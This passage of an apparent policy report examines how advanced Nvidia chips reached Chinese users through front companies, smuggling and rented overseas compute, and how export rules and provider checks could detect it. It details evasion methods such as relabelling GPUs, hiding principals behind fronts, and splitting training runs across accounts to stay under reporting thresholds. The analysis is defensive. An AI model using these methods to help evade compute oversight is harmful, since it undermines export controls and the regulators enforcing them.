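Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, was founded in 2023. It began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, which cites Bloomberg. Its parent company is Swiftdata, and it has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes). Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI quotes both figures from Bloomberg's reporting, and the subtraction is the same material balance that UN inspectors drew up for Iraq's growth medium:

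136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued ≈ 50,000 unaccounted for

Epoch AI estimates that the gap is equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, because most of the chips seem to have been newer models. But some of the unaccounted-for chips could have been in transit, in storage or at an address that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. The 86,000 figure also comes from Nvidia, which had an interest in a good result.

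Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and take a full inventory of its GPUs. Publishing that inventory, with serial numbers and addresses, would do much to settle the matter.

American investigators opened their inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce first acted publicly on 23 November 2026, when it added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, a register of organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. Commerce will refuse these licences by default.

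Publicity seems to have influenced the timing of Megaspeed's blacklisting more than any new discovery about the chips. Two weeks earlier, the press reported that American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive, who had close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Lawmakers and the Treasury Secretary then complained that Commerce had not yet listed the company (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The American and Singaporean investigations of Megaspeed continue.

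### Chinese-owned firms inside the United States

Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed's suppliers appear to have been Nvidia and Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres used to be called Inspur, after its Chinese parent. The US government put the parent on the Entity List in March 2023. The Californian business then changed its name but kept its offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, which retells a New York Times investigation.

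The New York Times used trade records from the data company ImportGenius to trace more than $3 billion in Aivres exports of servers with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. A CBS News report in November 2026 put the company's chip exports to Southeast Asia at $5.6 billion or more between April 2024 and February 2026. The buyers were two companies in Malaysia, one of them Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* repeats these figures and adds that Nvidia's website still listed Aivres as an "elite" partner.

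The second company in the CBS report is RiCloud AI, owned by Shenzhen-based Yuxing InfoTech. One of RiCloud's customers is Agencia Comercial Spirits, a small whisky importer that moved into AI in 2025 and has since committed to data-centre deals worth up to $598 million. This change of business isn't evidence of diversion. Tom's Hardware reports no number of chips for RiCloud, no criminal charge against either company and no reply from them.

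Unlike with Company-1, anyone could have discovered who owned these two firms. But Nvidia needs no export licence to sell to a company in California, because the sale is domestic, so an American supplier that saw only the buyer's name on an invoice had little reason to ask about Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware uses the word "fronts" loosely in describing such firms. The reports show Chinese owners and large exports, but do not establish whether anyone was acting for a hidden principal.

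### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted a network that had trafficked, or tried to traffic, more than $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips, according to Newsio's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China* (2025). A Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty, and two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and a man named Yuan, were in custody. Prosecutors alleged that the two men had conspired separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI firm, according to California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*.

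*Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement supporting the charges against Gong, gives the clearest account of the method. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the Houston company bought at least $60 million of GPUs from a large American technology supplier. Its money came from various entities, including companies in China. At least $1.5 million came directly from the Hong Kong logistics company, and other funds came through front companies. According to shipping records, the chips went on to China, some through Singapore and Malaysia. Epoch AI, working from the plea deal, lists 1,776 H100s for the Houston company, Hao Global.

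Other chips went to warehouses in New York and New Jersey. Workers there, whom the organisers called "engineers", allegedly removed Nvidia's labels and replaced them with ones reading "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented company. Export forms described the goods as adapters or "contactor controllers". One worker told agents that Gong had sent him on four or five such jobs and paid him in cash or by cheque. He said Gong never told him the purpose, but he suspected it "was not a good thing".

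Agents heard about the pallets on 10 May 2025 and interviewed a representative of the logistics company that ran the warehouse, who gave them photographs of opened Nvidia boxes. Orders from the Chinese logistics firm that used the warehouse had typically listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents, which ordinary paperwork would include. Two days later an undercover agent watched workers relabelling GPUs in New Jersey, and agents then detained the goods.

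The Gatekeeper network was much smaller and more conventional than the other three cases. It relied on false labels and customs descriptions, so one honest warehouse worker could foil it. Company-1's servers, by contrast, moved under their true description for most of the journey, and only the final buyer was concealed.

### Which warning signs hold up

No case shows all the usual signs of a front company: being recently founded, ordering far more than its business could need, changing its name, sharing directors with other firms and sending goods through several countries.

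Megaspeed was new when it started buying, but OBON had been registered since June 2018, with capital of 100 million baht (about $3 million) and a single director, according to Thai records cited in Thairath Online's *Thai Company Linked to Smuggling Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). A check that looked only for new companies would not flag a six-year-old computer wholesaler. Aivres is the company that changed its name. Goods crossed several borders in every case with documented shipments, but server supply chains normally do, and Supermicro's ordinary route already ran through Taiwan.

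The warning sign that holds up best is a mismatch between a company's chip purchases and its size or line of business. OBON was reportedly spending hundreds of times its registered capital, and the whisky importer had no history in computing. Smaller cases also fit. An estate agent has no plausible use for GPUs, but Janford Realtor, a Florida company, allegedly bought them as a front and exported them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

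Who pays for the chips is another useful sign, though fewer outsiders can see it. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with exporting tens of millions of dollars of chips through a company called ALX Solutions. The House Select Committee notes that the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than the stated end users. Banks and sellers can check for that mismatch without visiting a warehouse.

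Honest firms can show these signs too. Siam AI, a fast-growing cloud company in Bangkok, was only four months old when OBON announced a data centre to launch its service in May 2024. The two companies had the same chief executive around that time, and Siam AI has bought servers from OBON, among other suppliers. American authorities have not accused Siam AI of anything. Its chief executive says that it imports GPUs for its own use, and it denies sharing an office with OBON. In a boom, plenty of legitimate cloud companies are young and order more than their past revenue would justify. A screening rule strict enough to stop Megaspeed in 2023 would probably have stopped many of them too.

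### How the cases surfaced, and how slowly

Three of the four cases have dates that allow a comparison.

| Case | Start | First alarm | Supply cut or goods held | Public charge or listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | October 2023 (alleged) | October 2024, seller's audit | August 2025, after two temporary pauses | March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 2023 (founding) | 2024, American inquiry | June 2025, Nvidia's "no sell" list | November 2026 |
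| Operation Gatekeeper | November 2023 (alleged) | May 2025, warehouse | May 2025 | December 2025 |

The alleged Gatekeeper scheme ran for 18 months before agents detained any of the goods in New Jersey. In the Supermicro case, shipments paused twice before a lasting halt after 22 months. A training run of the size in the earlier example lasts three months, so if the chips had been for such a run, it could have finished long before the authorities intervened, even allowing time to install the machines.

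The causes of delay differed between cases. In the Gatekeeper case, investigators acted within two days of getting a tip. In the Supermicro case, there was an early warning, but people inside the company with an interest in the sales allegedly suppressed it. Investigators knew Megaspeed's name for about two years before the public listing, so the delay was not due to a failure of detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent partly blamed Nvidia, asking whether it had known its client and had really tried to avoid "obviously pass-through shell companies".

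Journalists uncovered Aivres through trade records, and documents have exposed other diversions too. Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* describes Shanghai loan filings that listed servers with banned chips. Company records and shipping data are slow to use, but Epoch AI notes, in explaining its detection rates, that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier transactions. This helps prosecutors build cases and treaty inspectors work out how many chips a state has, but it can't stop a training run that has already ended.

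### Ownership rules and their gaps

An Entity List entry traditionally covered the named company but not its legally separate subsidiaries. After Washington listed Inspur's parent company in 2023, American firms including Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries. The Commerce Department listed six of these in March 2025, as TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports. One of the six had meanwhile moved its registered address to about two kilometres from the parent's.

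In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by listed firms. But a company's ownership could fall below that threshold by design or by accident. According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported two months later that Inspur held only 33% of Aivres. Commerce suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. When it listed Megaspeed two weeks after that year ended, it named the parent and four subsidiaries individually.

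A second gap concerned Chinese companies that were not on any list but bought chips through subsidiaries outside China. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule had included a licence requirement for such sales. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and did not say whether that requirement survived. On 31 May 2026 Commerce issued guidance that the requirement did apply, but let companies keep using the chips they had already bought. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, interprets the guidance as a sign that American firms had sold chips illicitly. It also calls the gap a loophole, though sales through a loophole are usually legal. It is unclear how many chips were sold this way.

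Under the 2026 guidance, exports to a company need a licence, wherever the company is located, if its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. This test can cover companies that list-based rules miss. Some Chinese commentators say, without any official source, that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group now fully controls Aivres. Greatwall isn't on the Entity List, so its ownership would not bring Aivres under the Affiliates Rule, but exports to the foreign branches of a company with such a parent would need a licence under the parent test.

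Neither approach would have caught Company-1 if it was the Thai-registered wholesaler that Bloomberg's sources describe. Its declared nationality could have been accurate, and the alleged lie was about who would use the servers. Ownership rules work against a principal that holds shares in its front but not against one that only pays it, so a government hiding a training programme would have good reason to pay a front rather than own shares in it.

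The week before it listed Megaspeed, the US Commerce Department asked data-centre companies in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries to get a licence for any export of advanced chips, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing omits the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. If so, the ban would have a serious gap, because factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips. A BIS spokesperson disagreed, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made.

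To stop diversion, the House Select Committee recommends the STOP Shells Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The summary of its report does not explain how the STOP Shells Act would work, but a statute would be harder to suspend in a trade negotiation than the Affiliates Rule was. Gulf News reported in November 2026 that bipartisan export-control bills were on their way into the annual defence legislation, though it did not name the STOP Shells Act.

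The committee also describes a front that operated further up the supply chain, where ownership rules for finished chips do not apply. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered nearly three million chiplets (parts of a processor) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as if they were its own product, but they went to Huawei, which was under American restrictions. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. If the committee is right, inspectors who started counting at the factory, as the Iraqi precedent suggests, would have counted the chiplets correctly but attributed them to Sophgo instead of Huawei.

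### What the chips computed

None of these investigations has established what anyone did with the chips, and prosecutors have little legal reason to find out. To prove an export offence, they must show that controlled goods went to China without a licence. The charge is the same whether the buyer then trained a language model, ran a chatbot or resold the servers.

The size of the resulting clusters is unknown. The $2.5 billion of servers allegedly went through a network of brokers, and Bloomberg's sources described several end customers. Eighty thousand chips could have gone into a handful of large clusters or hundreds of small ones. Some banned chips do arrive in small lots. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months, bundled into larger contracts.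 Orders for fast networking equipment would be a clue to cluster size, but the published allegations against Liaw, Chang and Sun concern servers.

Diverted chips may also be somewhat less useful than the same number of legally exported chips. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for such systems, so the companies that own them have to manage repairs and updates some other way. Nobody outside those companies knows how much this slows them down.

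There is as little public information about the work done on the 86,000 Megaspeed GPUs that Nvidia catalogued as about the work done on the 50,000 it did not, although the uncatalogued GPUs have drawn most of the attention.

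## Rented compute: hidden users and what a provider can check

A developer that rents chips does not need to smuggle them. In the front-company cases, the hardware went somewhere other than the destination declared in the paperwork. Rented hardware can stay at its declared address while the developer's engineers either travel to it with their data or connect to it over the internet. Since 2025, journalists have described several such arrangements, all involving Chinese companies and American chips. American law generally allowed such rentals until November 2026, so the cases are not evidence of wrongdoing, but they do show what providers know and don't know about their customers.

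### The reported rentals

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, rents about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The chips belong to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which paid about $100 million for 32 racks of servers from Aivres, the Chinese-owned Californian supplier described earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, Aivres found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat committed to buying the servers. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed. Indosat had the servers in place by October 2025. The Journal published its story on 12 November, according to Mayer Brown's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025).

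INF Tech told the Wall Street Journal that it does no military research and complies with American export controls. Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers face the same regulation. Nvidia said that its compliance team vets partners before they receive its products, and Aivres did not respond, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. PC Gamer also says the servers arrived in China. That looks like a misreading, since Tom's Hardware places them at Indosat's own site, and INF Tech would not need to rent them from Indosat if they were in China.

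Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how a Chinese AI developer tried to hide its use of rented compute in Malaysia. The developer, which the report does not name, rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. It first used the data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited end users more strictly, the data centre asked it to switch to a Malaysian entity, which both companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer then registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. In early March 2025, four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. They loaded the data and later flew home with several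 hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters.

Malaysia's trade ministry said on 18 June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that Malaysian law does not class AI servers as controlled goods and that data centres may make their own commercial decisions. China's foreign ministry said it requires Chinese firms to obey local law and opposes coercing other countries into restricting their cooperation with China.

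Much larger companies also rent abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Such training had increased steadily since April, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to *Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI training to Southeast Asia amid US chip bans* (2025). OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* quotes a data-centre operator in Singapore as calling the business "all legally compliant". Retellings disagree about the chips used. TechSpot names chips related to the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore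 to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20. The H100 family is more plausible, because an operator outside China could buy chips stronger than the H20.

In March 2026 the Journal reported a bigger plan, in which ByteDance would use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, owned and run by a local company, Aolani Cloud. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* puts the cost at around $2.5 billion and the value of Aolani's existing hardware at roughly $100 million. Aolani told the Journal that it follows all export rules and that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim on them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. A purchase worth 25 times a firm's existing hardware is the kind of mismatch that exposed Company-1. Here the mismatch is explained by ByteDance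 being the customer, so an investigator who finds one should ask who the customer is before suspecting diversion.

The table compares these clusters with the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days. It counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s. Its figure of eight H100s per Malaysian server is a guess, because the Journal did not specify the model.

| Tenant and site | Chips | H100e | Time to match the example run |
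|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell | About 5,800 | About 5 months |
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | About 300 servers | About 2,400 | About a year |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 Blackwell | About 90,000 | 10 days |

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, publicly alleged that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and had also used similar hardware in Thailand, potentially to train its models. Moonshot had not publicly responded when *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported the claim. In November, CNBC reported that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot mainly wanted clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs for inference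 but had also asked about training.

Most of these tenants did not hide their identities from their providers. Indosat knew it was dealing with INF Tech, and Aolani has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Only the Malaysian tenant used a new company as a front, and it did so at the provider's request. The public learned about the rentals from people who spoke to reporters.

### Why renting was lawful, and what changed

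In January 2009 BIS, the American export-control agency, advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent computing capacity in Malaysia on chips it was not allowed to buy.

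The AI Diffusion Rule would have narrowed this gap. The Trump administration dropped it but warned American companies to act against customers who used their chips to train Chinese models. Mint points out that several intermediaries usually stand between the chip maker and the Chinese user, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has breached such guidance.

BIS reversed course in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers companies in, or controlled from, China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give such companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" in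 one data centre or several linked ones. That unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 750 H100s, or about 300 Blackwell chips

INF Tech's cluster is nearly eight times that size, and ByteDance's planned cluster would be 120 times that size. Providers already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Smaller rentals remain lawful.

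The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The legality of a large rental therefore depends on what the tenant computes. A tenant could rent chips for recommendations and later run a language model on them, and the provider would have little besides the tenant's word to show what the chips were being used for.

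### What the provider knows

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, AAAI conference, 2026) lists the data that cloud companies usually collect besides the size and length of each rental. For maintenance, they record network speed between machines, data flowing in and out, and energy use. Some also record how busy each chip is and how heavily it uses its memory. Providers do not collect customers' code, data or training settings, because that would breach their privacy.

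| Fact | What the provider has | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | The account that sends the money | The account may belong to a subsidiary or a front |
| Contract | Signatory, address, term | A new company can sign |
| Number of chips | An exact count, by type | Other providers may host the rest |
| Duration | Start, end and hours reserved | The tenant may continue under another account |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and often the other end | Data can arrive on hard drives |
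| Power | Consumption by room or rack | It shows load, not who benefits (a later section covers meters) |
| Data | Nothing, unless someone opens the files | Encryption can block even that |
| Purpose | The customer's own description | Nobody routinely checks it |
| Real principal | Whatever the ownership documents show | A front may only be paid, not owned |

Traffic between the machines is the best clue to what they are being used for, since training needs far more of it than inference. But a provider that recognises training this way still cannot tell whether the run is permitted or whose model it is.

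Carrying data in by hand can keep the transfer out of a provider's internet logs. The Malaysian engineers brought 80 terabytes on drives in suitcases because they expected an online transfer to take months. A dedicated one-gigabit-per-second line would have moved the data in about a week, but it would also have left a record of a large transfer from abroad. Data-centre staff presumably saw the drives. A provider that logs visitors and the equipment they connect would have evidence of such a delivery even when its traffic records look ordinary.

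The evidence available to a provider also depends on how the customer rents. If the customer uses the provider's own AI software, that software keeps records of its jobs, but if it leases whole servers and installs its own system, the provider has mainly hardware readings, network traffic and bills.

### Know-your-customer checks, step by step

Several proposals would require compute providers to check their customers. The details differ, but a complete scheme needs four steps.

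A reporting rule needs a threshold, because checking everyone who rents a chip would make the useful reports hard to find. Lawmakers can base the threshold on the total FLOP of a training run or on the size of the cluster a customer rents. Total FLOP is closer to what an AI agreement would limit, but the provider only learns the final figure after the run. The provider knows the cluster's size when it signs the contract, and BIS chose that measure. A tenant with 750 H100s would need 1,200 days to match the example run, so a single tenant below the threshold could not train a model of that size quickly.

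Next, the provider identifies the customer and its beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls it. Checking only the Malaysian company's directors would have turned up three local citizens. Checking one layer further would have turned up an offshore holding company, and the provider would then have had to ask who owned it. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to look for direct and indirect ownership or control. Since a front can work for a principal that owns none of it, the provider should also ask where the money for the rent comes from.

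Seferis and Fist note that cloud companies already hold customers' names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses, access times and device identifiers. These records often become useful only after an investigator identifies one front, because a payment account or device it shared with another customer can then lead to the next front.

Finally, the provider reports large or suspicious rentals to a regulator, or shares the information with other providers. BIS's rule instead requires a provider with a covered tenant above the threshold to apply for a licence. Chip suppliers must tell buyers about this duty and ask whether the buyers' data centres have such tenants. According to Jones Day, a buyer's refusal or inability to answer is a warning sign. The legal meaning of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

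In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. It had not finalised the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. A final rule would not have covered the best-documented rentals, because neither Indosat nor Aolani is an American cloud company.

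Commerce used customer checks more narrowly in January 2026, when it set conditions for licensing some chip exports to China. The buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register (2026). The Chinese buyer is therefore responsible for these checks, and American officials would struggle to verify them inside China.

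The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating rented compute by letting it control remote access to restricted technology as it controls exports, with licences and penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The Senate had still not passed it in mid-November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

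The lack of a statute could weaken the November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had itself pushed for the Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority to regulate this service. Anyone challenging the rule in court could cite this to argue that BIS lacked the authority to issue it.

Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, NDTV Profit reports. The cap could reduce such rentals, but a provider that does not know who controls its tenants cannot correctly calculate the share of its GPUs that Chinese firms rent.

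All these American measures are aimed at foreign users. They would not cover an American laboratory that rented chips at home to hide a training run from a future licensing authority. Catching it would require a general duty on compute providers, like the one banks have.

### Splitting one run among many accounts

A reporting threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. Compute structuring means splitting a training run across smaller rentals to avoid a report, as financial structuring splits a large transaction into small ones. To match the example run in 90 days under a limit of 750 H100s per tenant, a developer would need at least fourteen rentals that nobody connected to each other.

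Seferis and Fist sort the possibilities into three forms.

| Form | What the developer does | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Trains in stages under different accounts, passing on the half-trained model | The combined size and speed of successive jobs |
| Disaggregated | Trains at several places at once and combines the results | Regular, heavy traffic between the jobs |
| Masking | Makes training look like inference or a scientific simulation | High total compute, speed and internal bandwidth |

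The paper assesses the disaggregated form by reviewing the main ways of dividing training among chips. In data parallelism, every group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. After each step, the groups combine their gradients, the corrections that training makes to the model's numbers. Model parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips, and pipeline parallelism staggers the work so that chips holding later layers are not left idle. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers and needs the fastest links, so it suits a single cluster. Expert parallelism uses a model made of semi-independent parts, called experts, which can run on different chips. The paper concentrates on data parallelism, which it considers the most likely way to spread a run across accounts or providers.

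In the first stage of their two-stage detection method, the provider compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. The limit on total operations must be far below the legal threshold, because several small jobs may be parts of one training run. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

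The second stage adds up a customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, then jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, and then mixtures of both. If any combination exceeds the legal threshold, or runs fast enough to reach it within a few years, an inspector examines it more closely. The paper assumes that a developer would want to finish within about 18 months. It considers making a run take three years or more good enough, since the rest of the field would have moved on by then.

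They find detection feasible in each case, but for different reasons. Splitting a run into sequential jobs changes the names on the jobs but not their combined speed. Masking can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations and bandwidth that training needs. Parallel jobs must exchange updates between clusters, which is unusual because a training run normally needs to send little data outside its own cluster.

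The argument about parallel jobs is the least secure. Experiments that the paper cites cut communication about 500-fold by combining updates less often. Suppose that a model has 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, and that training takes a million steps. One full exchange is 800 gigabytes. With 500 times fewer exchanges, each site would still send:

800 GB × 1,000,000 ÷ 500 = 1.6 million GB, or 1.6 petabytes

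Over 90 days that averages about 1.6 gigabits per second, which a provider can easily measure. The total is twenty times the data on the Malaysian engineers' drives. The volume alone would not stand out at a site that also serves video or a popular chatbot, so the provider would need to look for the traffic's regular rhythm and its destination. The experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used only 32 chips and models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist accept that their method would fail if sites could train almost independently, for example by each training a separate expert and merging them at the end.

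For the method to work across companies, providers would have to pool the customer's identity, the number and type of chips, start and end times, total operations, speed, internal bandwidth and the traffic between jobs. One provider can see data leaving its building, but only the receiving provider's records can confirm that the data feeds another training job. The paper proposes sending this information to a central regulator, or sharing it among providers until one exists.

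Their conclusion rests on assumptions, and they did not test the method on real workloads. The most important assumption here concerns customer identity, because the second stage adds up the jobs of a single customer. Fourteen front companies would look like fourteen customers unless the know-your-customer check revealed that they had the same owner or exchanged data. If providers searched across customers, the traffic test could still connect fronts that train in parallel, but not fronts that take turns and carry the model between sites on a drive.

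A second assumption is that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. This looks optimistic, given the capacity of Indosat, which rents servers to INF Tech. At 40% utilisation, Indosat's 32 racks would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 months, just within the paper's time limit. Any telecoms company that can spend $100 million on servers would therefore have to join the scheme. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold also looks too high, given that most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly needed less compute. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold each year, and recommends revising the limits regularly.

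Lower limits would raise the false-alarm rate. A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for any purpose would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs and expect the burden to be acceptable, because only a few companies can afford frontier training. But growing companies now rent thousands of chips to serve their users, and most of them would qualify for inspection. The inspector would need a quick way to clear them, such as asking for evidence of their users.

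### Three objections

Usage records can reveal trade secrets even if nobody reads the customer's files. A rival that learned when and for how long a laboratory rented 20,000 chips could guess when the laboratory's next model was due. Seferis and Fist reply that providers already collect most of these data, and that reports could carry customer identifiers in place of legal names. If an inspector needed more detail, special hardware could certify facts about a job without exposing its code or data, though Seferis and Fist cite an estimate of two to four years to build this into chips and servers. Identifiers would still require somebody to hold the real names and ownership records, because two fronts with the same owner must receive the same one. A regulator or an independent clearing house could do this, but either would become an attractive target for spies.

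Another difficulty is that a cloud law binds only providers within its jurisdiction. Singapore has said that it is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' export controls, although it will not condone firms that misuse its name to avoid them. According to The Decoder, Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for moving high-performance American chips out of the country, but these permits do not affect tenants who rent chips that stay there. Moonshot's reported talks in Europe suggest that renters will look elsewhere if one region becomes difficult.

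BIS has responded by attaching its conditions to the chips. The November rule applies to foreign data centres that hold chips under American jurisdiction, and under it countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter controls. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users. These conditions should work fairly well on providers that want Nvidia's next generation of chips, but they give Washington little hold over providers that use Chinese chips, or that obtained American ones illegally and do not expect to buy more. Seferis and Fist concede that a pooled system would need cooperation between the United States, the EU and China, which they call the main obstacle.

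The hardest case is a provider that is itself a front or that helps its tenant hide. The Malaysian data centre asked for the new signatory, so regulators relying on its honesty would have learned nothing. According to The Korea Times, Megaspeed bought chips from American suppliers and rented computing power to Chinese companies, so it would have been both a customer for its suppliers to check and a provider responsible for checking its own customers.

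One response is to add a check on the provider itself, as BIS does by requiring chip suppliers to ask about the data centre's tenants. But the supplier has a financial interest in the sale. Nvidia says it vets its cloud partners, yet Megaspeed became its largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say Company-1 produced false leases for an auditor, and a false list of tenants would be easier to make.

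An inspector could instead compare the provider's billing records with how much its machines were used. The example cluster, running for 90 days, uses 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, a real cloud business would have billed about $43 million. If the machines were busy and no such payments arrived, the inspector could ask about the gap, much as with the missing growth medium in Iraq. A well-funded principal could close the gap by paying full price through several fronts, but this would create bank records for each of them. If the provider were the principal's subsidiary, the principal could declare the chips as the provider's own use, and no tenant would appear in the books.

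## Document searches: tenders, company filings, customs data and serial numbers

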